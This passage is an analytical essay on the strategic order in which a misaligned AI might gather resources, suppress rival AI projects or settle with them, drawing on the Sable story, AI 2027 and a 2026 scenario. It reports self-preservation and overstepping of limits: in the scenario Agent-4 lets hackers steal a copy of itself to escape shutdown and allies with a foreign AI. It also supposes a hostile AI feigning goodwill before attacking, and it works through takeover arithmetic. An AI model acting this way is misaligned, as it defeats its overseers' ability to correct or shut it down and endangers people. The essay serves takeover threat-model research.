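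This order is partly a storytelling choice. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect one AI to cross an important threshold before the others, but also that a story about factions of AIs would have been harder to write. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path, and that Sable could plausibly have leapt straight to superintelligence. It would then have had little need to spend months gathering money or sabotaging competitors. They acknowledge in *Why did you pick this setup?* that any particular guess about the path is likely to be wrong.

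### Four situations

Whether an AI would remove rivals before gathering resources probably depends more on the number and strength of those rivals than on its patience. The table shows the most likely first step for a patient maximizer in four situations.

| Situation | Likeliest first step | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leader with no close rival | Growth | A high chance that a dangerous new project will appear soon |
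| Two equal AIs | Settlement | No way to enforce a deal, or a large advantage to striking first |
| Many projects close together | Growth and alliances | One project pulling far ahead |
| A leader that cannot detect hidden projects | Growth | Hidden projects that need very little hardware |

A lone leader can usually wait until it is stronger before it shuts out possible competitors. Suppose it has a 90% chance of shutting them out permanently today and would have a 99% chance after two years of growth. If a new rival has a 1% chance per year of appearing and defeating it, waiting gives the leader about a 97% chance overall. If that danger is 10% a year, waiting gives it only about 80%, so it should shut out competitors first. The leader might block other AI projects early and still leave most people alone, because it needs them and they pose little danger without an AI of their own.

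Two equal AIs have good reason to settle before either grows much, because growth by one would upset the balance between them. If both paused growing, they could negotiate for ten years and lose almost nothing. The handover would be harder. *AI 2027* describes one in which the two sides gradually replace themselves with a jointly designed successor. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own machines already replaced, as well as everything the other side had. Without such an arrangement, each AI would have to keep growing in case the other did, and either might attack if surprise gave it a large enough advantage.

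An AI that attacks one of many closely matched projects exposes itself to the rest, so it does better to grow and find allies. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written with help from the team behind *AI 2027*, describes three American companies within a month of each other and a Chinese one about six months behind. Agent-4, an American AI, expects that its developer may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with the Chinese AI. The American government then orders Agent-4's shutdown. The two AIs estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world. If they wait, the United States will use its greater computing power to outpace them.

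They settle instead. The Chinese AI gets half of space, its ally Agent-4 gets a quarter, and an AI that works for the United States and its allies gets the remaining quarter. Together, the Chinese AI and Agent-4 get 75% of space instead of a 10% chance of getting everything. Their share is larger than their strength would justify because the American AI wants to avoid mass deaths and dislikes gambling. To keep the peace until a new AI can enforce the deal, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. All three AIs accept this severe limit on growth in return for security, and nobody expands into space until decades later.

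A leader cannot suppress or make a deal with a project it cannot find, but it may be able to outgrow it. The treaty in the 2026 scenario depends on keeping undeclared computing power below 5% of the total. At that level, the leader could have at most 19 times as much as all the hidden projects combined. If it then doubled its computing power five times while the hidden projects stayed the same size to avoid notice, it would have up to 608 times as much. This advantage would not help much if a hidden project could make a decisive discovery with little hardware. In that case, the leader might act against everyone who could be hiding such a project, as Sable does when some laboratories are out of its reach.

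### Telling the orders apart

An AI that acquires chips and factories could be following any of these orders, because it needs resources in all of them. Its choices would be more informative when it could make itself safer only by giving up some growth. An agent that put security first would accept verified limits on its own growth if its rivals accepted them too. It might also use up resources to slow a competitor down, even if that slowed its own growth. An agent that put growth first would refuse such limits and leave weak competitors alone until they became dangerous. If an agent devoted most of its resources to its final goal while a dangerous rival was still growing, it would probably not be a patient maximizer.

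Researchers could look for these patterns by simulating agents that divide a budget each turn among upkeep, growth, action against rivals and the final goal, then changing one condition at a time. If resources lasted longer, patient agents should spend less on the final goal at first, but should not delay growth that protects them. If rivals could see an agent's growth, settlements or attacks should come earlier. If agents still attacked first when waiting would clearly improve their odds, the arithmetic would be a poor guide to their behavior.

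It would help to know when real AI systems could do without people. Signs would include chip factories and power grids that ran for long periods without human workers, and robots that could repair each other. Cotra would also want to know whether poor touch and clumsy hands are what limits robots. Until AI reaches that stage, its restraint toward people is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile AI would need them too. Restraint after that stage would be better evidence but not conclusive, since the AI in *AI 2027* spends its last months before the attack curing diseases and ending poverty.
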